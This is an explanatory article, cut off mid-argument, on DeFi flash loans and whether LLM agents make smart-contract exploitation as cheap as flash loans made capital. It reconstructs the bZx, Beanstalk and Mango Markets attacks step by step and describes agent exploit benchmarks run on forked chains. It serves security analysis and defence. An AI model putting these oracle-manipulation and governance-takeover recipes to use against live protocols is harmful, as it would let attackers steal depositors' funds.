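# Flash loans, AI agents and the cost of attacking decentralised finance

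## How flash loans and LLM agents work

A flash loan is a loan of cryptocurrency that requires no collateral, because the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction that pays it out. Flash loans exist only in decentralised finance (DeFi), where programs on a blockchain do the work of banks and exchanges. Since 2020, traders have used them to profit from price differences between markets, and attackers have used them to exploit flaws in DeFi programs with almost no money of their own. Attackers still needed the skill to find a flaw, but agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do some of that work. This raises the question of whether agents reduce the expertise needed for an attack, as flash loans reduced the capital needed.

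### Smart contracts and atomic transactions

A blockchain is a database that many computers share and update. Users change it by submitting transactions, which the network adds in successive batches called blocks. On Ethereum and compatible chains, users can also store programs called smart contracts, which hold and move assets by fixed rules without a human approving each step. A DeFi protocol is a set of smart contracts that offers a financial service. Lending protocols, for instance, pool deposits and lend them at interest. Decentralised exchanges keep pools of two or more tokens (digital assets recorded on the chain) and let anyone swap one for another.

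The code of a smart contract is public, and nobody can reverse a completed payment. A flaw in the contract's rules can therefore allow direct theft, as Xiao, Killian and colleagues point out. They tested AI agents on smart contracts in a project of the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes.

Lenders on a blockchain generally do not know who their borrowers are and cannot sue them, so they usually require collateral worth more than the loan, which excludes borrowers without assets. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) put the collateral required at the time at between 125% and 150% of the loan.

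Flash loans avoid the problem because blockchain transactions, like those in older databases, are atomic. A transaction can contain many steps across several smart contracts, and either every step takes effect or the network cancels them all. A smart contract can include a condition that triggers the cancellation. Mandin (2025) notes in *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, that the sender of a cancelled transaction still owes gas, the fee for processing it.

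### The loan, step by step

The borrower begins by writing a smart contract that contains everything to be done with the money. There is no pause for second thoughts later, since the transaction runs from start to finish without further input. On Aave, a large lending protocol, it goes like this:

1. The borrower's contract requests an amount of some token from the lender's contract.
2. The lender's contract transfers the money and starts the borrower's program.
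3. The borrower's program acts: it swaps tokens, pays off a debt, or does whatever else its author wrote into it.
4. The lender's contract collects the loan plus any fee. If the full amount is not available, the whole transaction reverts, meaning that the network cancels every step.

If the borrower's program loses half the money in step 3, step 4 fails, the network undoes the first three steps, and the lender's balance returns to what it was before. Saggers, Alemu and Mnohoghitnei write in *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that defaulting borrowers "never receive the loan in the first place". The lender therefore doesn't need to check a borrower's identity or wealth, and can lend out the entire pool at once. The remaining risk, as Qin and colleagues note, is a flaw in the lender's own smart contract.

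A flash swap is a variant of the flash loan that lets the borrower repay in a different token of equal value. In another variant, the flash mint, the lender creates new tokens for the loan and destroys them on repayment, so the loan is not limited by the size of a pool. Mandin counted only about 4,000 flash mints among nearly 24 million loans.

The borrower pays the lender a fee only if the transaction succeeds, but pays the network for gas either way. Fees have fallen. Aave charged 0.09% in 2020, and *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi*, a 2025 literature review, gives 0.07% for its second version and 0.05% for its third. Aave's documentation confirms 0.05% as the third version's starting rate, which holders of its governance token can vote to change. Other large protocols charge nothing. Morpho's *Flash Loans* page lists the service as free, and according to OpenZeppelin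 (2024), loans are free in Uniswap v4, the fourth version of a large decentralised exchange, because of how it settles its accounts. The sample program in Balancer's *Flash Loans* guide returns exactly the sum it borrowed. The average fee across all the lenders in Mandin's data was about 0.003% of the loan. Competition can push fees that low because the money is back in the pool before the transaction ends, so another loan costs the lender nothing.

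Gas depends on how much computing a transaction needs, so borrowing ten million dollars uses no more gas than borrowing ten thousand if the steps are the same. Saggers and colleagues found that flash loans on Ethereum use roughly 15 times as much gas as a standard DeFi transaction because they involve many more steps. The extra gas hardly matters on the cheaper chains. Across the 11 chains in Mandin's data, the gas fee for a flash loan was typically two or three cents.

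### A worked example

Arbitrage means buying an asset in one market and selling it at a higher price in another. Suppose a token is slightly cheaper on one decentralised exchange than on another. A trader buys a million dollars' worth on the first, sells it on the second, and makes 0.2% after the exchanges' fees, typically 0.05% to 1% per swap, and the price movement that so large a trade causes. The trader has only enough money for gas, assumed here to be 20 dollars, and borrows the million at a fee of 0.05%.

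| | The trade works | The price gap closes first |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 1,000,000 dollars, repaid | 1,000,000 dollars, cancelled |
| Gain on the two swaps | 2,000 dollars | none |
| Loan fee | 500 dollars | none |
| Gas | 20 dollars | 20 dollars |
| Result for the trader | 1,480 dollars gained | 20 dollars lost |

In the second case, a rival has traded on the same gap a moment earlier, so the two prices now match. The borrower's program ends up with at most 1,000,000 dollars but owes 1,000,500. The lender's check fails, and the network cancels the loan and both swaps. The trader still loses 20 dollars. The trader would have needed a gain of 520 dollars, or 0.052%, to break even.

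A trader with a million dollars to hand could skip the loan and save the fee, but would have to keep the money idle while waiting for a chance to use it. Mandin puts the choice in a formula. Borrowing is cheaper when

ρ < R / (R_f + θ_f)

where ρ is the probability of finding an opportunity in a given period, R the interest that idle money forgoes over that period, and R_f and θ_f the loan fee and the extra gas per dollar borrowed. In the example the two costs add up to at most 0.052%. If idle money could earn 5% a year, or 0.0137% a day, the threshold is about 0.26, so a trader who finds such a trade on fewer than one day in four should borrow. Rare opportunities favour the flash loan, and a flaw that lets someone empty a protocol is a very rare opportunity.

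Real trades of this kind can be larger. Qin and colleagues report that on 31 July 2020 an arbitrageur borrowed 2.048 million USDC, a token worth one dollar. The arbitrageur swapped it for another dollar token in one pool, swapped that back in a second pool, and kept 16,182 dollars, about 0.8% of the loan.

The 20 dollars of gas is the least certain number in the example, because traders who spot the same gap bid against each other to go first. *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (2026) measured these fees for a related trade that does not depend on flash loans, arbitrage between exchange pools on the Base blockchain and a conventional crypto exchange. When Base processed transactions every two seconds, arbitrageurs grossed 10,200 dollars per day and spent 5,700 of it, or 56%, on network fees. After the interval fell to a fifth of a second, the share was 12%. Much of the 1,480 dollars may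 therefore go to the network when several traders compete for a gap.

### Who uses flash loans, and for what

Mandin found nearly 24 million flash loans on 11 Ethereum-compatible chains up to January 2025, worth over 3 trillion dollars in total. The year 2024 accounted for about 10 million of these loans and 2 trillion dollars of the total. These sums count each loan in full although it lasts for a single transaction, so they measure turnover and are a poor guide to how much credit exists at any moment. The average loan on Ethereum exceeded 3 million dollars, compared with about 40,000 on the next chain, while the median arbitrage loan was around 100 dollars or less.

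Arbitrage made up over 75% of the loans. Besides earning the trader a profit, it brings prices on different exchanges back together.

A second use is liquidation. When the collateral behind an ordinary DeFi loan falls too far in value, many lending protocols let anyone pay off the debt and take the collateral at a discount. A liquidator can use a flash loan to pay off the debt, then sell the collateral and repay the flash loan, all in one transaction. The protocol gets rid of a risky loan, and the liquidator keeps what is left from the sale.

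Flash loans also let people rearrange their own debts. Normally, a borrower who wants to switch the collateral for a loan from one token to another must first find the cash to pay off the loan. With a flash loan, the borrower's program can pay off the old loan, swap the freed collateral for the preferred token, pledge that token for a new loan, and use the new loan to repay the flash loan.

Mandin also identified two harmful uses, attacks on protocols and wash trading, in which a trader swaps back and forth to fake a high trading volume. The sorting is approximate, since it relies on which contracts a transaction interacted with and, for attacks, on public reports. It leaves more than 13% of loans unexplained. On average, these loans were significantly larger than those for any other use except attacks, and closer in size to those used in attacks. Mandin therefore suspects that many of them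 were attacks that went largely unreported.

### Price oracles

A lending protocol needs a price for its collateral, but a smart contract cannot look one up on the internet by itself, so it reads the price from a price oracle. Some oracles are services that collect prices elsewhere and publish them on the chain. Chainlink is one such service, and the fourth version of Aave relied on it exclusively at launch, according to The Defiant's *Aave V4 Launches on Ethereum Mainnet*. Other oracles take the price from the pool of a decentralised exchange.

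Pool prices move with every trade. In the simplest design, which Qin and colleagues describe, the exchange keeps the product of the two token amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 10 units of token A and 10 of token B, so the product is 100 and the price is one A per B. A buyer who wants 5 B must leave the pool with 5 B and 20 A, and so pays 10 A, or two A per B. The pool now holds four times as much A as B, so its price is four A per B. A protocol that used this pool as its oracle would value B at four times its earlier price, although nothing outside the pool had changed. Moving the price this far in a large pool takes a huge sum, but a flash loan can provide it, and manipulated oracles became the most common element in flash-loan attacks.

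### LLM agents, test harnesses and forked chains

A flash loan provides only money. Mandin observes that to use one, a trader also needs a custom smart contract and a way to scan the markets in real time, and an attacker needs a detailed understanding of how contracts go wrong. LLM agents might supply these skills and tools.

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reading their results. An agent asked to check a smart contract might open the source code, guess at an error, write a small program to test the guess, read the output and revise. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the software that runs this loop, called the agent harness or scaffold, from the software that sets the tasks and grades the results. Experiments on smart contracts often combine the two in a test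 harness, which gives the agent its tools, starting conditions and score.

An agent's results depend on both the model and the scaffold it runs in. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, ran the same models in different scaffolds, and in five of six comparisons an open-source scaffold beat the model maker's own by 1.7 to 5 percentage points. Results also vary between runs, because an agent may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. An attacker needs only one success, and an agent that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight, so a score means little without the number of attempts.

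The experiments take place on a forked chain, a private copy of a blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. Every contract on the fork, including the exchange pools, has the code and balances it had at that moment. Blockchains are deterministic, so the same transactions, run from the same starting state, always produce the same result on the fork as on the original chain. An agent can empty a contract on the fork without taking anyone's real money.

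Xiao and colleagues built a test called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. The harness copies the chain as it stood at a set block and gives the agent the target's source code and balances, along with tools for writing and running programs against the copy. The agent has 60 minutes. The harness then runs the agent's finished program and checks whether the agent's holdings of the chain's own currency, such as ether, have grown by at least 0.1 units. The simulated revenue in dollars is the gain multiplied by the exchange rate on the day of the historical attack. Xiao and colleagues never ran an attack on a live chain.

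Other harnesses follow the same pattern. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that gives a model six tools, runs each attempt on a forked chain and feeds the results into the next attempt. EVMbench, from OpenAI and two partners, replays agents' transactions to verify an attack, and also scores agents on finding and repairing flaws (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*).

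On a forked chain, a flaw can be priced by comparing the agent's balance before and after the attack. The agent must convert what it takes into the chain's own currency, so the figure already reflects the lower prices it gets for selling a lot at once. The figure doesn't account for rivals who might exploit the flaw first or developers who might intervene during the attack. Flaws in most software can't be priced this directly, because people have to guess how many users are affected and what the repairs will cost.

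SCONE-bench also starts each agent with 1,000,000 units of the chain's currency, worth billions of dollars if that currency is ether, so the agent does not need a flash loan. An attacker without money would need one and have to fit everything that depends on the borrowed sum into a single transaction.

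## What flash loans changed for attackers

Aave began offering flash loans in January 2020, and within weeks attackers were using flash loans to steal. Two attacks that February took money from people who had lent ether, Ethereum's currency, through bZx, a protocol for loans and leveraged trades. Qin and colleagues reconstructed both attacks from public transaction records.

### The two attacks on bZx

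The attack of 15 February exploited margin trading, in which a trader puts down a deposit and the protocol lends several times as much for a bet on a price. The attacker took a flash loan of 10,000 ether from another protocol and used a little over half of it as collateral for an ordinary loan of 112 WBTC, a token that tracks the price of bitcoin. The attacker deposited another 1,300 ether with bZx to bet that ether would fall against bitcoin.

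To place the bet, bZx had to buy WBTC. It bought on Uniswap, from a pool that held only half as much ether as bZx was about to spend. As a result, it paid 110 ether per WBTC when the market rate was under 37. The attacker then sold the 112 borrowed WBTC into the same pool at the inflated price and repaid the flash loan.

At this point the attacker had 71 ether and still owed 112 WBTC, with 5,500 ether pledged against the debt. Over the next two days the attacker bought WBTC in small lots at normal prices, paid off the debt and got the collateral back. The profit was 1,194 ether, or about 350,000 dollars. If the price of bitcoin had jumped during those two days, the attacker could have lost the collateral, which came from the flash loan, but would still have kept the 71 ether, worth about 19,000 dollars.

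bZx had in effect assumed that a newly opened bet would be worth more than the loan behind it. At the price bZx paid, this one was under water from the start. The protocol's code even contained a check that should have cancelled the trade, but the contracts did not run it properly.

The attack of 18 February took place in a single transaction and targeted bZx's price oracle, which took its prices from two decentralised exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ether from bZx itself and spent 900 of it on those exchanges buying sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar. The purchases raised the price of sUSD there to about two and a half times its earlier level. The attacker then bought more sUSD in a third market, where it still sold at close to the old price, deposited all of it with bZx and borrowed 6,799 ether against it. At the normal price, the deposit was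 worth only about 4,100 ether. The attacker repaid the flash loan, abandoned the deposit and kept 2,381 ether, about 635,000 dollars.

bZx had assumed that prices on two exchanges would match those in the wider market. They normally did, but anyone with enough ether could move prices on both and borrow against collateral valued at the distorted prices before other traders could respond.

Arbitrageurs use flash loans on the same exchanges, and Qin and colleagues decline to call the loans themselves malicious or benign. They suggest two signs of an attack: the borrower creates a distortion within the transaction and profits from it, and the profit is someone else's loss.

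### Returns on a tiny outlay

| | 15 February 2020 | 18 February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Flash loan | 10,000 ether | 7,500 ether |
| Network fees | 132 dollars | 119 dollars |
| Profit | 1,194 ether, about 350,000 dollars | 2,381 ether, about 635,000 dollars |
| Profit as a share of the fees | about 264,000% | about 534,000% |
| Profit as a share of the loan | 12% | 32% |
| Loss to bZx's lenders | 2,331 ether | 2,700 ether |

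Qin and colleagues put the return on both attacks above 500,000%, although their dollar figures support this only for the second. The returns are so large because they divide profit by outlay, and the attackers' only outlay was the network's fees. If gas had cost half as much on 18 February, the return would have passed a million percent, but bZx's lenders would have lost the same amount.

Someone who had carried out the same attack with 7,500 ether of their own, then worth about 2.1 million dollars, would have made the same profit of 2,381 ether. Their return would have been 32%, which is still high, but only people with about two million dollars available could have earned it.

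In a March 2020 summary of their work, Qin and colleagues write that more capital would not have raised the return on either attack, because the protocols involved did not hold enough money for a bigger one. The attacker's profit is also a poor measure of the damage, since bZx's lenders lost nearly twice what the attacker gained on 15 February. Most of the difference stayed in the distorted Uniswap pool, as a profit for whichever trader moved the price back.

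An attack in September 2026 returned about 300 million percent, hundreds of times the bZx record, although the theft was only a fifth larger. *Hacker turns 25 cents into 46 billion fake Bitcoins to steal $770,000* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a smart contract of the Symbiosis exchange lacked a basic check on the size of a number.

### Mango Markets, an attack with real money at risk

A flash loan does not help an attacker who needs the money for longer than one transaction. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about 110 million dollars from Mango Markets, a DeFi platform for trading and lending, with a scheme that resembled the second bZx attack. Eisenberg built a large position tied to the price of MNGO, the platform's token, pushed the price up by buying MNGO on other exchanges, and then borrowed other customers' assets against the apparent gain.

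Eisenberg had to make the purchases on several exchanges over many minutes, so he needed millions of dollars in advance. He risked losing that money if other traders sold enough MNGO into the rally to bring the price back down before he could withdraw anything, because no smart contract would have cancelled the purchases. When a flash loan attack fails, the whole transaction is cancelled and the attacker loses only the gas fee.

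Eisenberg also faced prosecution. A jury found him guilty of fraud and market manipulation, but on 23 May 2025 a federal court in New York overturned the verdict. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), prosecutors had not sufficiently connected the trading to New York, nor had they proved that Eisenberg made a false statement, which the wire fraud charge required. According to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025), the judge acquitted him of one charge and threw out his convictions on the other two, leaving the Justice Department to decide whether to bring those charges again. Prosecutors have since appealed, arguing that the judge "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

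The ruling did not establish that people may take whatever a protocol's code lets them take. The court did consider how Mango worked when it asked what the platform's users could expect of each other. But WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court judged the MNGO trades on other exchanges by their effect on the broader market, where Mango's own rules were no excuse. The second bZx attacker also moved prices on exchanges that other people were using.

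### How much attackers stole with flash loans

Economic attacks with flash loans became more frequent after February 2020, and Qin and colleagues, in a later version of their paper, put the total loss at over 100 million dollars. Tim Hall, a professor at the University of Winchester, and Remo Stieger, formerly of SyntiFi Risk Intelligence, published a much longer count in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. Chowdhary (2026) reports their results in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*.

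Hall and Stieger scanned 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains and found 254 successful attacks on DeFi between February 2020 and July 2024. The attacks cost 6.568 billion dollars in total. Of these, 72 involved flash loans and cost 1.211 billion dollars.

Flash loans featured in 28% of the attacks, but those attacks accounted for only 18% of the losses. They took about 17 million dollars on average, compared with about 29 million for the other 182 attacks. Attackers evidently did not need flash loans to steal large sums. An attacker who obtains a protocol's private keys, for instance, can simply transfer the funds.

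Individual flash-loan attacks took between $80,000 and $197 million, and those that took $10 million or more accounted for over 88% of total losses. More than 80% of the losses occurred on Ethereum, where Mandin found that the average flash loan is also by far the largest.

One attack on a protocol's voting system cost 181 million dollars. The date and amount of a loss listed in *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) suggest that the protocol was Beanstalk Farms, which lost 182 million dollars on 18 April 2022. Beanstalk gave users votes in proportion to their holdings, and a large enough majority could enact a proposal immediately. The attacker borrowed enough to form that majority alone and voted to hand over the protocol's funds. The attack exploited Beanstalk's assumption that anyone with so large a stake would still hold it a minute later, and did not depend on any price being wrong.

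Hall and Stieger sorted the attacks into 14 types in two groups. The attacker either manipulates the price that a protocol reads or exploits a logic flaw, which is an error in the protocol's own rules or accounting. Logic flaws accounted for 28% of flash-loan losses from February 2020 to January 2022 and 55% from February 2022 to July 2024.

The direction of this change is plausible, given the defences that protocols adopted in those years, but its size depends on a handful of cases. The 197 million dollar attack and the one on the voting system make up 31% of all losses in the study. Moving one such case between periods or groups would change the percentages considerably. Estimates of individual losses also differ. *Security Analysis of DeFi* lists a flash-loan attack on the protocol PancakeBunny in May 2021 at 200 million dollars. Hall and Stieger's data cover that period but contain no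 loss that large.

Hall and Stieger conclude that flash-loan attacks are a significant threat "but not existential". Their reasons are that flash-loan use kept growing and that losses exceeded 0.5% of the value borrowed in only one six-month period.

The second reason is weak because it compares losses with the value borrowed, which measures turnover. By Mandin's count, borrowing came to about 2 trillion dollars in 2024. At that rate, attackers could have stolen 5 billion dollars in six months without exceeding half a percent of the value borrowed. That is most of the losses that Hall and Stieger recorded for all of DeFi over four and a half years. Comparing losses with the deposits that attackers can reach would better show whether DeFi can survive them. The verdict may well still be right, since DeFi did survive the losses, although some individual protocols did not.

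### Defences against borrowed money

Because a flash loan lasts for a single transaction, the main defences make sure that nothing important depends on what happens within one.

One defence is for the protocol to use an average price over, say, the last 30 minutes instead of the current price in an exchange pool. Each price is weighted by how long it lasted, so a price that exists only in the middle of a transaction has no weight. Suppose an attacker pushes a price from 1 to 4 and holds it there for 12 seconds, the time between two blocks on Ethereum. The 30-minute average rises to just 1.02. To get it much higher, the attacker has to keep the price up for many blocks while arbitrageurs sell into it, and a flash loan can't pay for that. The drawback is that the average also lags when a price really collapses, so a lending protocol may accept collateral at a value it no longer has.

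A protocol can also take its prices from an outside service such as Chainlink, so that distorting one pool achieves little. Chainscore Labs, a blockchain consultancy, recommends combining the two methods and using time-weighted averages from several sources. Neither method makes manipulation impossible. Eisenberg moved the price of MNGO on the outside exchanges, which was feasible because few people traded the token. But he had to put real money at risk, so these defences restore a requirement that flash loans had removed.

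For votes, the remedy is a delay. A protocol can count only the tokens a voter held at an earlier block, so that borrowed tokens carry no votes. Or it can make every approved proposal wait a few days before it takes effect, which gives other users time to react. In their summary of March 2020, two years before the attack on Beanstalk, Qin and colleagues asked whether delays in governance voting and price oracles would make sense.

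The same list contains blunter ideas. Exchanges could refuse trades that come from flash loans, or refuse coins that were not in the sender's account one block earlier. They could also stop any single transaction from paying more than twice the expected price. That limit would have blocked the first bZx attack, in which bZx paid three times the price, but not the second, in which the attacker overpaid by only around 60% on the two exchanges. Qin and colleagues conceded that none of their proposals was foolproof and that all would get in the way of normal use. Most flash loans go to arbitrage, so a ban on trades with borrowed money would hit arbitrageurs first.

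### Why logic flaws remain

All of these measures protect the information that goes into a protocol, but they don't help when a protocol mishandles correct information. Chainlink's *Understanding Economic Exploits in DeFi* similarly distinguishes technical bugs, where a contract fails to carry out its intended logic, from economic exploits, where the contract works as written and the attacker manipulates the market around it. Chainlink, which sells price data, says such data addresses only economic exploits.

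Reentrancy is a well-known technical bug. A contract pays out a withdrawal before updating its records, which lets the recipient's program withdraw the same money again. This can happen even if every price the contract reads is accurate. *Security Analysis of DeFi* notes that attackers used flash loans to exploit this bug in the protocol Grim Finance, and to claim the same rewards twice from another, Popsicle Finance. The borrowed money made the withdrawals and the claims larger.

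Price defences might not have protected bZx on 15 February either. bZx had written the correct check, but its program failed to run it. Protocols can hire auditors to look for such errors, but each protocol has different rules and so can contain different errors. By contrast, any lending protocol can adopt an averaged price as a standard component.

The standard defences seem to have helped, judging by losses across DeFi. According to CryptoSlate's *DeFi's old hack vectors are fading*, annual losses fell from 2.62 billion dollars in 2022 to 534 million in 2024 as flash-loan attacks and attacks on bridges, which move assets between blockchains, became rarer. Logic bugs caused 89.1% of the losses in 2025. Total losses also depend on the price of cryptocurrency and the luck of a few attackers, so the defences can't be credited with the whole decline.

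The claim that flash-loan attacks are fading also depends on how they are classified. A thief who takes out a flash loan of 100 million dollars to exploit an accounting error has used both a flash loan and a logic bug, but a table that lists one cause per attack will show only the bug. Several of the largest thefts of 2025 combined the two.

### Flash-loan attacks in 2025 and 2026

Cetus, a decentralised exchange, lost 223 million dollars in May 2025. The cause was an overflow, which happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the space the program has reserved for it. According to Zealynx's *Flash loan attacks*, borrowed liquidity made the flaw profitable. The loss is larger than that from any single flash-loan attack in Hall and Stieger's data, which end in July 2024.

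On 3 November 2025 the exchange Balancer disclosed that an attacker had drained more than 100 million dollars from an older version of its system. The flaw was in how the contracts rounded numbers. Rounding errors are usually worth a tiny fraction of a cent, and many people who looked at the code had missed this one. In *How Flash Loans Amplified a Rounding Error into a $100+ Million Loss*, Chan, Lam and Shipp attribute the scale of the theft to flash loans, which the attacker used to magnify the error.

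A much smaller loss can do more harm to the victim. Bunni, another decentralised exchange, lost 8.4 million dollars to a flash-loan attack and shut down in October 2025. Chowdhary reports that Bunni said it could not afford to relaunch securely.

Two cases from the autumn of 2026 were smaller still. In October an attacker took about 1.01 million dollars from a vault on the Avalanche blockchain that divided its deposits into tranches, or classes of shares. According to EconoTimes' *Avalanche Tranche Vault Loses About $1.01 Million in USD Coin (USDC)* (2026), the security firm Blockaid said the attacker used a flash loan to redeem shares at an inflated value for the vault's remaining reserves. The stolen token was USDC, whose issuer can freeze coins by blacklisting an address, but Blockaid found no such freezes or recoveries in 60 major exploits.

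In November, about $308,000 left the lending protocol MORE in roughly ten transactions. EconoTimes' *MORE's Wrapped Flow (WFLOW) Reserve Loses About $308,000 in Exploit* (2026) reports Blockaid's early account that a flash loan preceded the liquidation of a large position and left the protocol with debts that the collateral no longer covered. Blockaid called its figures approximate, and the withdrawals were continuing when it raised the alarm.

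### Did flash loans create attackers or enlarge flaws?

People who study these attacks describe the role of flash loans in two ways, and Qin and colleagues use both in one paragraph. They write that flash loans "democratize the attack, opening this strategy to the masses", and also that they are "merely a mechanism that accelerates these attacks".

On the first view, flash loans opened attacks to people who had lacked the money to carry them out. Saggers and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that flash loans "give hackers the toolkit to highly leverage their potential attacks". The second bZx attack supports them, since it cost $119 with a flash loan and would have required about $2 million without one.

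On the second view, the problem is the flaw in the protocol. The security company Hacken writes in *Flash Loan Attacks* that flash loans "are not the vulnerability. They are the amplifier." A wealthy attacker could have robbed bZx without a flash loan, as Eisenberg did with Mango Markets. It follows that a protocol is not safe if it is safe only while no user has enough money to attack it, and that its developers should fix the flaw rather than restrict flash loans.

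This is good advice for developers, but it doesn't refute the first view, because amplification can determine whether an attack happens. Imagine a rounding error that yields 0.01% of whatever sum passes through it. Someone with 1,000 dollars would make ten cents and might spend more than that on gas. Someone with 100 million dollars would make 10,000 dollars for the same gas. Before flash loans, only the very rich had any reason to exploit such a flaw, and they had other uses for their money.

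Few flash loan attacks are on record, even though anyone with a few dollars for gas has been able to borrow millions since 2020. Hall and Stieger found only 72 successful attacks in four and a half years, or about four every three months. Some attacks surely went unreported, as Mandin suspects, and nobody knows how many attempts failed. But even ten times as many would be a small number for a crime that requires almost no money and can pay millions. Attackers still had to find a flaw that the developers, and often professional auditors, had missed, and then write a program that exploited it without an error.

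## The case that agents make expertise cheap as flash loans made capital cheap

If anyone can now find and exploit a flaw by running an LLM agent for a few dollars, a person with neither capital nor training could rob a DeFi protocol. Separating the attacker's costs makes this claim easier to judge.

### The five parts of the cost

An attack has up to five costs: the capital it needs, the skill and labour of finding a flaw and turning it into a working program, the fees for carrying out the attack, failed attempts, and the risk of being caught.

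Flash loans cut the cost of capital. According to the survey *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), they "eliminate the capital barrier assumed by traditional finance". They also made some failures cheaper, because a cancelled transaction costs only gas. They may even have raised the skill required a little, because the attacker has to fit everything into one transaction.

Fees rose slightly, but they are small next to the sums involved. Kou and Shen (2026), in *Sunk Slippage Is Not a General Cost*, worked through an attack on a contract called Burner. The attacker needed 70 ether, worth about $256,000 at the time, to push up a token's price in an exchange pool. Burner traded at the distorted price, and the attacker sold the tokens back into the same pool. They calculated that the attack brought in $7,403 before costs. Trading cost $1,096 and gas $80, and a flash loan at 0.09% would have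 cost another $230, leaving the attacker about $6,000.

An attacker who buys a token to push up its price can recover most of the money by selling back into the same pool, even though each successive token costs more. Kou and Shen found this pattern in 51% of 149 price-manipulation attacks, while the attacker lost the money for good in only 6.7%. They conclude that the costs that matter for most attacks are gas, loan fees and competition from rivals.

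On this view, agents cut the cost of skill and labour. They would also make failed searches cheaper, which may matter more. An expert who studies a protocol for a month and finds nothing has lost a month's work. Xiao and colleagues ran an agent on thousands of contracts, at an average of 1.22 dollars a run. Most of the money went on contracts in which the agent found nothing, so a search like this is affordable only if each failure is cheap.

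Flash loans and AI agents do little to change an attacker's risk of being caught. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026), a paper on defending contracts against LLM agents, points out that stolen assets go directly to a pseudonymous attacker, but that was true before flash loans existed. An agent might lower the risk by replacing a human accomplice who could inform on the attacker, or raise it if the company that sells the model keeps records of how customers use it.

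| Part of the cost | Effect of flash loans | Claimed effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Falls to a small fee or nothing | None |
| Skill and labour | None, or a slight rise | Falls to the price of running a model |
| Fees for the attack | Slight rise | None |
| Failed attempts | A failed transaction costs only gas | A failed search costs only the run |
| Risk of being caught | Little or none | Unclear |

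The comparison is strongest as a claim that flash loans and good enough agents both turn a requirement very few people could meet into a small charge almost anyone can pay. With a flash loan, robbing bZx took 119 dollars in network fees instead of a fortune. A good enough agent would replace years of practice with a few dollars per contract.

### Why the two are complements

Economists call two goods complements when a fall in the price of one makes the other more valuable, as with cars and petrol. Capital and expertise are complements in many attacks. A loan of 100 million dollars is useless to an attacker who knows of no flaw to exploit, and many flaws are profitable to exploit only with a large sum.

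The rounding error described earlier yields 0.01% of whatever passes through it. Suppose finding it costs 20,000 dollars in expert labour, or 2,000 with agents. This example ignores gas and loan fees.

| | 1,000 dollars of the attacker's own | A flash loan of 100 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labour | 20,000 dollars lost | 10,000 dollars lost |
| Agents | 2,000 dollars lost | 8,000 dollars gained |

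The attack is worthwhile only when both capital and expertise are cheap. The figures are invented, although 2,000 dollars is close to the 1,738 dollars that Xiao and colleagues spent for each vulnerable contract their agent found. If real flaws resemble this one, agents are more dangerous in a market with flash loans than in one without them. Agents make it worthwhile to look for some flaws that did not justify an expert's time, even with borrowed millions.

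Past attacks are consistent with this argument. In Kou and Shen's data, 84.6% of the price-manipulation attacks used flash loans or similar borrowing. The data come from a public collection of reproduced attacks that contains only successful ones, so they can't show how many of these thefts would have happened anyway with the attacker's own money. The figure also doesn't apply to attacks in general. Of the 901 attacks in the full collection, 38% didn't involve an exchange pool and exploited flaws such as bookkeeping errors or missing access controls.

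Attackers can exploit some flaws without capital. If a contract lets anyone take over the owner's powers, an attacker can do so and withdraw the money. Gervais and Zhou tested their agent, A1, on 36 historical attacks and classified nine of them as access control. For such flaws, cheap expertise would be enough without a flash loan.

Flash loans also help agents that trade on their own account. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), another survey, notes that the loans let these agents carry out arbitrage and liquidations that would otherwise take substantial capital up front. It also lists the loans as a threat to these agents, because an adversary can use them too.

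### The money that test harnesses supply

The leading experiments assume cheap capital. A1 starts each attack on Ethereum with 100,000 ether, worth roughly $130 million to $360 million on the dates of the attacks tested, and 10 million each of two dollar tokens. On BNB Chain, a cheaper network, it starts with 100,000 units of that chain's currency and the same amounts of dollar tokens. Gervais and Zhou explain that this lets the agent build an attack without relying on flash loans. When they sorted the historical attacks by type, they likewise treated the flash loan as a technique and looked for the underlying flaw.

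A1's accounting works much like a flash loan with no fee. After the attack program has run, the harness converts any surplus tokens into the chain's own currency and buys back any that are missing. The attack counts as profitable only if no balance ends up below its starting level. The program also runs in a single call, as a flash loan requires. In principle, an attacker could replace the reserves with borrowed money if a lender had enough of the right token at that moment.

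SCONE-bench gives the agent more, 1,000,000 units of the chain's currency, which would be worth about 3.7 billion dollars in ether at the price in the Burner case. That is more than a thousand times the average flash loan on Ethereum in Mandin's data. Flash loans can be larger than the average, and most attacks need far less than the whole balance, but the score doesn't depend on whether the agent could have borrowed the money it used.

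Both harnesses therefore assume that capital is free and available in any amount the attack needs. Treating it as free does little harm. Kou and Shen deducted trading fees and the cost of a flash loan from the profits of 13 attacks that had made money, and all 13 remained profitable. In the Burner case, which they also reproduced with simulated money, the missing loan fee was less than 4% of the recorded profit. The fee would matter if the margin were very thin. A single pass through the rounding error above earns 0.01%, which would be a profit with a free lender but a loss with Aave, which charges 0.05%.

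Neither harness tests whether an agent could arrange the loan. The agent would have to find a lender with enough of the right token and write the loan into its program. Other experiments offer hints about whether it could.

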